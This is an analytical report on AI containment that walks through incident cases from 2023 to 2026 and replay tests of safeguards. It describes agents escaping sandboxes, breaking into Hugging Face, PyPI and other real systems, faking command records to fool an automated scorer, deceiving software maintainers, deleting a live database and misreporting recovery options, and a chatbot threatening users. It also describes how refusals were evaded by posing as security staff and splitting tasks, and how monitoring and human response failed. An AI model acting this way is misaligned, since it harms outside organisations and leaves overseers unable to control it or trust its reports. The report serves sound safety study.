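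### Why harm may lag behind skill

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a strong reason not to treat such calculations as a countdown. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. It also distinguishes capability from power, since a highly capable system can do little if nobody gives it the means to act. Access limits, audits and shutdown mechanisms can therefore still work as systems become more capable.

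Physical and institutional bottlenecks support this view. An agent that steals money still has to get it past banks, and one that designs a dangerous object needs materials, a workshop and people to build it. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was unsurprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

But such bottlenecks are safeguards or circumstances, so they may not hold against a more skilled system. The argument is also weaker for purely digital harms, and institutions sometimes adapt quickly. OpenAI reports that its researchers' daily work changed substantially during 2026 as they adopted agents. Slow institutions can also hurt defenders. A water company that takes two years to approve a new security tool is vulnerable during that time to attackers who need no approval.

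Defenders also have the same models. OpenAI argues that more capable systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. A software company can have one model search its code for flaws before attackers do and another monitor its own agents. It has the advantage of seeing its own code and systems, and it can often test them with a new model before attackers get that model. However, it has to fix the flaws it finds and get its customers to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. If defenders use better models well, s could rise enough to offset a higher a. Containment would then depend on safeguards rather than inability.

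### Signs that the margin is holding

In June 2026, METR still thought that models' limited capability did more than their alignment to contain the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. For evidence that this limit is lasting, successive models would have to fail at the same early step of the same harmful task, with safeguards off and testers trying hard to make them succeed.

A long plateau in AI performance on tasks that require judgment would also be reassuring, particularly about covert action. METR's ratings for evaluation design have improved, which is evidence against a plateau, but they cover only one kind of task, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Companies granting agents fewer permissions per task would be another good sign, as would permissions at least growing more slowly than skill.

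A drop in visible misbehavior would not be enough to show that models had become safer. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, and METR took some comfort that OpenAI had caught and reported such behavior. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

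## Case reports from 2023 to 2025: failures that went no further

Time horizons and usage figures describe models in general. To learn why one particular failure stayed small, an investigator has to go back to the record of that failure and ask four questions:

1. What did the system attempt?
2. Could it have completed the attempt if nobody had tried to stop it?
3. Did the attempt test any safeguard?
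4. What ended it?

The third question is the easiest to get wrong. An attempt tests a safeguard only if it reaches the safeguard and would have continued without it. The agent at the payment form never reached the bank's alert, so its failure did not test that alert.

### Threats without the means to act

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Within days the chatbot was threatening some of them. The philosophy professor Seth Lazar received the blackmail threat that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. After Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it told him that it could report his location to the authorities and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal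 info*.

The chatbot could do none of this. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that it could search the web, summarize what it found and write text. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* lists sending email and booking flights among the features that users were still requesting. Von Hagen told TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* that he did not feel at risk, because the tool's capabilities were limited. The chatbot mainly lacked access. It could easily have written a damaging letter to a university, and with an email account it could have sent one. Whether it would have done so is unknown, since the threats may have been only text in the style of an angry character.

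Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that such systems can also convince or threaten people, and called the chatbot "a warning shot". He had a fair point, since a chatbot needs no tools to frighten someone. Microsoft had filters that could withhold harmful replies, but their results were mixed. Lazar's screen recording shows the threat to him appearing and then vanishing, by which time he had read it. A reporter for Tom's Hardware watched the app erase provocative replies before they were complete. One erased answer named two researchers whom the chatbot accused of harming it, and the reporter got the same names by asking again.

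Microsoft attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model. A follow-up post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, announced limits of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day for each user. According to Fortune (2023), these limits accounted for most of the improvement, though the chatbot also began declining questions that it would have answered a week earlier. The limits made threats rarer, which lowers N in the formula. They do not explain why no threat led to anything, because the chatbot could not have acted on one in a long session either. Microsoft reported within days that many users were asking for longer chats again. Longer chats and an email tool, both of which users wanted, would have made the threats more serious if combined.

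Two months later, a user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, an open-source program that has a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes what it did next. Because the user had asked for destruction, the episode counts as a failure only by the standard of what the model's developer intended.

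ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet nuclear bomb and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then asked a helper agent, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons, but the helper refused. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching by itself. By the end of the video of the run, it had posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers and had no other effect on the world.

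The helper kept refusing despite an attempt to get around its refusal, but this didn't stop the main agent, which could run the same searches itself. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* gives the simpler explanation that ChaosGPT lacked "both the intelligence and the means" to use dangerous weapons. The newsletter adds that once someone builds a system capable of severe harm, a single person asking it to cause that harm would be enough.

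### Low stakes in an office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* reports that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. These mistakes cost little because the shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets. They would have cost far more if the agent had run purchasing for a large company.

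On March 31, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another company to restock the shop. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model cannot do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

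The agent's email tool only simulated sending, so none of those emails could leave the experiment. This was a safeguard of sorts, but it only kept some puzzling messages from reaching a security team. The episode itself ended by chance. The agent worked out that it was April Fool's Day, made up a meeting in which security staff had explained its behavior as a prank, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or exactly how the agent recovered.

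Anthropic then repeated the experiment with better models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, so this is the only one of these cases with something like a second trial. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with losses largely disappeared, but the agent was still easy to persuade. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, the agent and a second AI agent acting as its manager were both ready to sign. Another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The shop agent also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague objected.

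People stopped both plans, apparently because they happened to be reading the conversation. Anthropic had also given the agent no means of payment, which was a sturdier safeguard because a person had to check every purchase. The onion contract involved about $260 worth of onions, so little money was at risk anyway. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. Still, the upgrade reduced the clumsy losses much more than it reduced the agent's readiness to agree with whoever was talking to it.

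### Actions that the agents completed

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a product with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant it was to change nothing. The agent was clearly able to cause this damage, and the first safeguard, the code freeze, failed.

The second safeguard was the ability to restore an earlier version of the database. The agent told Lemkin that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version, but he then found, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". This is the clearest case here of a safeguard limiting the harm, because it undid a deletion that had already happened. It also came close to failing, since Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had believed the agent. According to Fortune (2025),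 he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. An agent trying to make the loss permanent would have had reason to say the same thing, and with enough access it could have deleted the backups too.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode for the agent, better recovery, and automatic separation of the development database from the one customers use. Tom's Hardware reported that he also promised that a code freeze would hold in future. The separation is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

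The other case arose while researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME through trial and error. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the researchers' own training servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the alarms with the agent's records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

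ROME got further than the invented agent at the payment form. It had the skill and access to obtain computing power for a purpose nobody had approved, and it did so. The researchers say the firewall flagged the traffic but do not mention that it blocked any. By the first warning, the agent was already acting outside its sandbox, and people needed several more warnings to find the cause. They then tightened the agent's restrictions and improved its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). An outsider cannot fully rule out that a person planted the mining code, but the alarms matched the agent's own steps, which makes this less likely.

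### A hacking campaign run by people

The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was misuse directed by people, so it is good evidence of what Claude could do at the time but little evidence of what it would attempt unprompted. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours looking for a way in, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

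Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have stolen logins that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Claude was too unreliable to run the campaign alone, but the group still broke into organizations because its operators made up for the errors. An inability margin therefore depends on who is using the system. The margin for attacks without human help was also short-lived. About seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network on its own.

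The campaign tested two of Anthropic's safeguards. The first was Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, which the operators got past by posing as security staff testing a client's defenses and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The training does work against blunter requests. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, reports its author's direct request for a hacking program, which Claude Code refused. The second safeguard was monitoring, which detected the sustained activity. Anthropic then banned accounts over ten days as it found them.

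The bans ended Claude's part in the campaign, but the damage may have continued, since Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to breached systems on to other teams. It is also unclear why most of the targets escaped. Claude's invented findings, the targets' own defenses, the operators' priorities and the bans could each explain some of the escapes, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

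### What the records leave out

Each of these cases is on record because someone noticed it and told others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists tweets and press stories as its sources on Bing's threats. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, is dated March 7, 2026, the day Axios ran its story and about three months after the researchers published their paper. The entry's explanation of why the case qualifies begins with an unrelated chatbot lawsuit that the Axios story had mentioned in passing.

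People notice clumsy failures more easily than skilled ones, which can distort the record. Suppose 100 failures come from systems too weak to do harm and 100 from systems able to do it. Clumsy attempts leave error messages, so people notice 80 of the first group but only 20 of the second. In the resulting record, 80% of the systems were unable to do harm, although the true share is half. Other biases push the opposite way, since news outlets report a deleted database but not a failed attempt to delete one. Records also miss many cases where safeguards worked, because nobody writes an article when a filter blocks a command. The size of these biases is unknown, so nobody can correct for them.

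Even fewer people see failures inside companies, because an agent working on a company's own servers has no outside testers watching it. Microsoft said that its internal testing would not typically have found the long conversations in which Bing went wrong, and that it had opened the chatbot to outside testers to find such cases.

The answer to the second question, whether the system was able to act, is also usually an inference. Replit's agent and ROME showed their ability by acting. But nobody gave the Bing chatbot an email account to see whether it would write to von Hagen's university, or let ChaosGPT run for a year.

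The companies involved wrote most of the accounts. Anthropic's report on the hacking campaign lacks the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same attack, according to commentary on it. Anthropic also argues in the report that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defense, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest because it sells Claude. Company accounts are not always flattering, though: Anthropic published its shop agent's blunders in detail, and the ROME researchers disclosed a lapse that outsiders might never have discovered. The best-checked cases are Bing and Replit, where users posted their own evidence.

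The table gives the most likely answers to the four questions. The 2023 systems could not have carried out what they threatened or planned. In 2025, two agents completed unauthorized actions, and people limited the damage afterward. This fits the trend in ability, but six cases chosen for good documentation are too few to confirm that trend.

| Case | What did the system attempt? | Could it have completed it? | Did this test a safeguard? | What ended it? |
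|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Threats to expose and ruin users | No, it had no tools to act with | Yes, filters removed some threats, partly too late | Limits on chat length ended most threats; inability kept them empty |
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Destroying humanity, at a user's request | No | Barely, one helper agent refused | The demonstration stopped |
| Anthropic's shop, 2025 | Bad deals, an illegal contract, confused emails | Partly, at low stakes | Yes, simulated email and human checks | Staff objections and chance |
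| Replit, July 2025 | Deleting a live database | Yes, it did | Yes, the code freeze failed and recovery worked | The user restored the data |
| ROME, 2025 | Mining cryptocurrency through a hidden connection | Yes, it did | Yes, the firewall raised the alarm | Researchers tightened the restrictions |
| Hacking campaign, 2025 (misuse) | Break-ins at about 30 organizations | Yes with human help, probably not alone | Yes, refusals failed and monitoring worked late | Anthropic banned the accounts |

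## Case reports from 2026: agents that broke into real systems

ROME and Replit's agent did their damage on computers that people had given them to work with. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all disclosed incidents from the first seven months of 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, or tried to. Each break-in happened while testers were measuring how well models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The remaining safeguards were isolation, monitoring, and the targets' own defenses.

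### OpenAI's agents, May to July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes that mostly lack direct internet access. Agents get the software they need from an internal store. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, many agents shared one login to this store and used it to get out of their sandboxes.

On May 8, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through the software store, but accidentally left a file there in the process. On May 12, another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a document it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through the store.

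The sandbox stopped the agent in the May 8 attempt, and a reviewer could have counted that as a success. By May 26, other agents had exploited a flaw in the same store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

At about that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scans of the research network. Responders traced the scans to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

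Agents then overloaded the store, which crashed on July 4. An investigation found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

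Some of them guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tests. On July 10 one agent found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and posted them to a new message board. On July 11 agents extracted some of a Hugging Face server's own credentials, and that afternoon one of them ran commands on a server. Less than 13 hours after compromising that machine, they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). By July 13 they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

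Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16, having already reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose model it used. A day later OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data.

On July 19 an alarm went off at OpenAI while agents were breaking into the company's own research systems. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had found keys that earlier agents left behind. The next day investigators found Hugging Face logins in files the agents had saved, and the two companies realized they might be investigating the same intruder. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

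OpenAI's monitoring had worked on June 27 and again on July 5, before the break-in to Hugging Face's production servers began on July 11. The failure was in how people responded. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous runs and staff stop half of those, the monitor and staff together stop only 45% of dangerous runs.

### What the agents wanted

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained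 to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret string. Many of the tasks are impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to calculate the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any string obtained without using the flaw. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

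The belief was false. Hundreds of agents broke into a company for information they did not need. OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated string.

Wijk and colleagues found that, of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. An AI model sorted the agents, and the researchers had no time to check the sorting closely. The Decoder, by contrast, described the goal as stealing test solutions, and OpenAI also writes of agents looking for answers online.

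The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. One agent declined because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

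### What limited the harm at Hugging Face

The agents' narrow goal did much to limit the harm. An attacker who wanted money could have used administrative access to encrypt the company's data and demand a ransom. According to Fortune (2026), every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. However, the agents took credentials and private data and placed some of the data in public repositories, encrypted in at least one case.

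The coordinating agent that had organized much of the cheating stopped pursuing Hugging Face once other agents found no link between the company and the ExploitGym programs. This limit came from what the agent was inclined to do, so it would not have protected Hugging Face if its servers had held something useful to the agents, or if somebody had told the same model to destroy data.

Hugging Face's own defenses also helped stop the attack. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company then revoked the stolen credentials and locked the agents out on July 13. The safeguard worked, but only after the attack had run through a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

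A different safeguard hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack logs, the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers.

Most of the agents' actions failed, but they attempted so many that a high failure rate offered little protection. The Decoder reports roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute. Even a 1% success rate would have meant 176 successes. A few failures did limit the harm. Hugging Face's permissions kept one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from reaching the wider cluster, and a change that agents proposed to a private code repository was never used. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted file in the software store with one they controlled, but OpenAI found no sign that any other system loaded it.

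Luck also helped contain the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since no agent had discussed running out of time. The remaining agents still managed to download source code before Hugging Face shut them out more than a day later, when activity had already fallen a long way. It is unknown whether the lock-out would have worked as well against the full group.

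### Deception aimed at a scorer

The agents worked hard to falsify records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed (about 7%), an agent had faked the recorded form or output of a command. These fakes were small, obvious tests, and whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they said it was to trick the automated scorer. Agents rarely tried to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent gave a malicious code change a bland description. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

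This is reassuring about the agents' goals, but less so about their abilities. A fake command that fools a scorer can also fool an engineer who reads the same log. The investigators could reconstruct the attack partly because almost none of the agents on the board were trying to hide from them. There was also too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They didn't notice it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

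### Harder tasks and longer budgets

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Agents have little reason to look for another way to finish a task they can complete legitimately.

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A longer run may make an agent more willing to break rules, or it may only give the agent more time to start. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per hour of beginning to probe its sandbox. Over three days, the chance that it does so is about 51%, even if it becomes no more willing to break rules. OpenAI's data do not separate the two explanations. Under either one, N, the number of harmful attempts, rises as agents work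 for longer.

Training contributed too. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took administrator rights over the machine, changed the time and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had also deliberately made this model persistent. It rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, unlike the invented agent at the payment form.

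### Four break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden string it had to retrieve.

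In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, it found the real one and broke into it in four runs. Each time, it recognized that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

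In another test, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a number, but they all failed. The invented agent at the payment form stopped at a similar obstacle, but Mythos 5 found a free email provider that the registry had not blocked and opened the account.

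The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package passed on the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into its database, though the model had no prior information that the company existed.

In the third case, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

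All three relied on basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. An agent that can choose among thousands of real targets needs to find only one with a weak password, so tests on hardened networks are a poor guide to *a*, the chance that an attempt causes harm if nothing stops it.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after being unable to abort its task, and the first search had missed the break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It has studied the January incident less closely than the others because it found that incident later and the model was an early version of an old one.

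### AISI's test with Mythos 5

Anthropic's models got online by mistake, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the five other models did so in none of their 44 combined. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, an agent searched the internet and found an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It proposed a change that contained malicious code. To get the change accepted, it researched the maintainers, wrote to them under invented names and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who summarized AISI's technical report, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment,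 and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When this person warned others about malware, the agent publicly denied the claim and backed up the denial from its second account.

A maintainer refused the change. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic, which the agent had used to get around some of the code-sharing site's restrictions. The team ended all the runs within an hour. AISI knows of no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

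This agent deceived people, which almost none of the agents at OpenAI did. The difference may be due to the obstacle rather than the model's character. This agent had to get past a human maintainer, while OpenAI's agents thought they only had to get past a program.

AISI also says it had left internet access open because it considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In effect, it had been relying on an unwritten inability argument.

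### The four questions

The table applies the questions from the 2025 cases.

| Case | What did the agents attempt? | Could they have completed it? | Did this test a safeguard? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May to July | Getting online, then breaking into Hugging Face for clues about a test | Yes, they did | Yes. The sandbox failed, OpenAI's alarms worked but staff let tests go on, and Hugging Face's detection worked late | Many agents stopped by chance, then Hugging Face shut out the rest |
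| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Breaking into outside systems | Yes, it did | Isolation was missing, and no one noticed for months | Less closely studied |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Taking data from a real company with the target's name | Yes, it did | The company's defenses failed | Apparently the runs ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Spreading a malicious package | Yes, it did | Yes. PyPI removed the package after an hour, but a security company's scanner leaked credentials | PyPI's removal stopped the spread, and the run later ended |
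| Claude research model | Breaking into a company it found by scanning | Yes, it did | The company's defenses failed | The model stopped itself |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Getting malicious code into a public project | Possibly, with a less careful maintainer | Yes, human review worked | The maintainer refused, and AISI ended the runs |

Limited ability does little to explain why the harm in these cases stayed contained. In five of the six cases in the table, the agents got into a real system, and in the sixth a person had to stop them. The harm stayed limited mainly because the agents were pursuing little beyond a test score. The safeguards that worked belonged mostly to outsiders, who did not know they were part of an AI test.

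### Operational error, misalignment or a genie

Anthropic at first considered its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." On this reading, people set up the tests incorrectly and the models behaved reasonably given their prompts. Willison took a similar view of AISI's case, calling attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and with the cyber filters off.

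AISI had misconfigured some prompts, so that agents wrongly believed no solution existed within the rules. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI did cut its agents off, and they broke out, then broke out again after OpenAI repaired the hole. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

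*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) uses the term "genie behavior". A genie grants a wish as worded, whatever the person meant. The term fits Opus 4.7 well. Anthropic told it to attack a company with a certain name and set no boundaries, and it attacked a company with that name. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

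The comparison to a genie that follows its instructions too literally fits OpenAI's agents badly. Their instructions clearly told them to use only the specified flaw, and they spent days trying to hide that they had disobeyed. Many also gave up their own chance of success to help other agents. Some crashed their own target programs as an experiment, knowing that this would almost certainly make them fail. An overly literal tool would have had no reason to do that. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, which may explain the behavior, but nobody had asked them to collaborate here.

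Anthropic revised its account as it learned more. In July, it said Claude had believed the real internet was part of the simulation. It later conceded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its own beliefs.

The evidence against Mythos 5 was the strongest. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the run, without the preceding context, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than the model had been during the run. When the model saw such evidence during the run, it had also remarked that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated. Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

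The revision also undercut the most hopeful finding in the first account. In July, Anthropic had reported that its newest model stopped when it realized its target was real, which could have been a sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic re-ran that episode, the model kept attacking on most tries, so the original stop may have been luck. In the first account, Anthropic singled out Opus 4.7 for continuing after it recognized a real system, but in the revision it was most concerned about Mythos 5, a later and more capable model.

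Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal their actions, so misalignment here does not mean that the models had plans of their own. OpenAI also calls its agents' behavior misaligned, but describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That description is generous, because the message board and the first escape had appeared during ordinary training two months earlier, and AISI saw agents leave messages for one another under quite different conditions.

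The best-supported explanation for the behavior of OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 is misalignment, which reached the outside world through operational error. For Opus 4.7, a careless setup and an overly literal model explain most of what happened. Whichever explanation is right, limited ability no longer provides the protection it used to.

Hugging Face detected the attack and went to the authorities before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the attack was a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get." A more capable group of agents trying to avoid human attention would have left much less for the investigators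 to read.

### How much outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, and they credit it with sharing more than a thousand transcripts, including the models' reasoning. But the terms of their inquiry excluded much of what matters for containment. OpenAI limited the period to June 26 to July 13, which left out the first escape in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on July 19. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though the researchers say it removed nothing important without a note saying so.

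During their first two visits, they also worked with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected and which turned out to hold about 30% of the relevant activity. A third visit raised this to just over 90%. They could not question the research model that led the attack, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published.

METR has agreed on broader terms with Anthropic. It will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI is also arranging a METR review of its case. Wijk and colleagues examined the period that included OpenAI's June 27 decision to let the run continue, but they could not ask about that decision, so the only public account of it is OpenAI's.

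## Replay tests: would safeguards have stopped the same models?

The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 ran without most of the protections that customers' agents have. Misuse filters were off in each case, and OpenAI's agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer of the company's coding product. The incidents therefore show what the models could do with few safeguards, but not how many of the same attempts a commercial product's safeguards would have stopped.

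OpenAI and Anthropic have since revisited their incidents and tested the protections that were missing. Their results are the strongest evidence that safeguards could have contained these models even though limited ability no longer did.

### How to re-run an incident

No researcher sent the agents back onto the real internet. The tests used three methods:

| Method | What the researchers do | Main weakness |
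|---|---|---|
| Scoring a recording | They run a filter over the saved record of an incident and count the actions it would have stopped. | The recorded agent cannot react to a block. |
| Resampling | They restart a model from a chosen point in the record, often with one detail changed, and watch what it does next. | The model inherits the harmful steps already in the record. |
| Simulated copy | They build a similar situation from scratch, with another AI model playing the outside world. | The model may notice that the situation is artificial. |

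### Restoring the protections

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. It compared its simple instructions for research models with the full setup of Codex, its coding product, whose standing instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could cut the rate to less than 1% of the baseline.

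OpenAI states this result as a ratio, so the remaining risk depends on the baseline. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the Codex setup had cut that number to 1% of that, about seven would have joined. Seven could still do damage, since a single agent found the logins that others later used, though a group that small would also have drawn in fewer newcomers. In the formula N × a × (1 − s), this protection lowers N, the number of attempts, but does not stop an agent that tries anyway.

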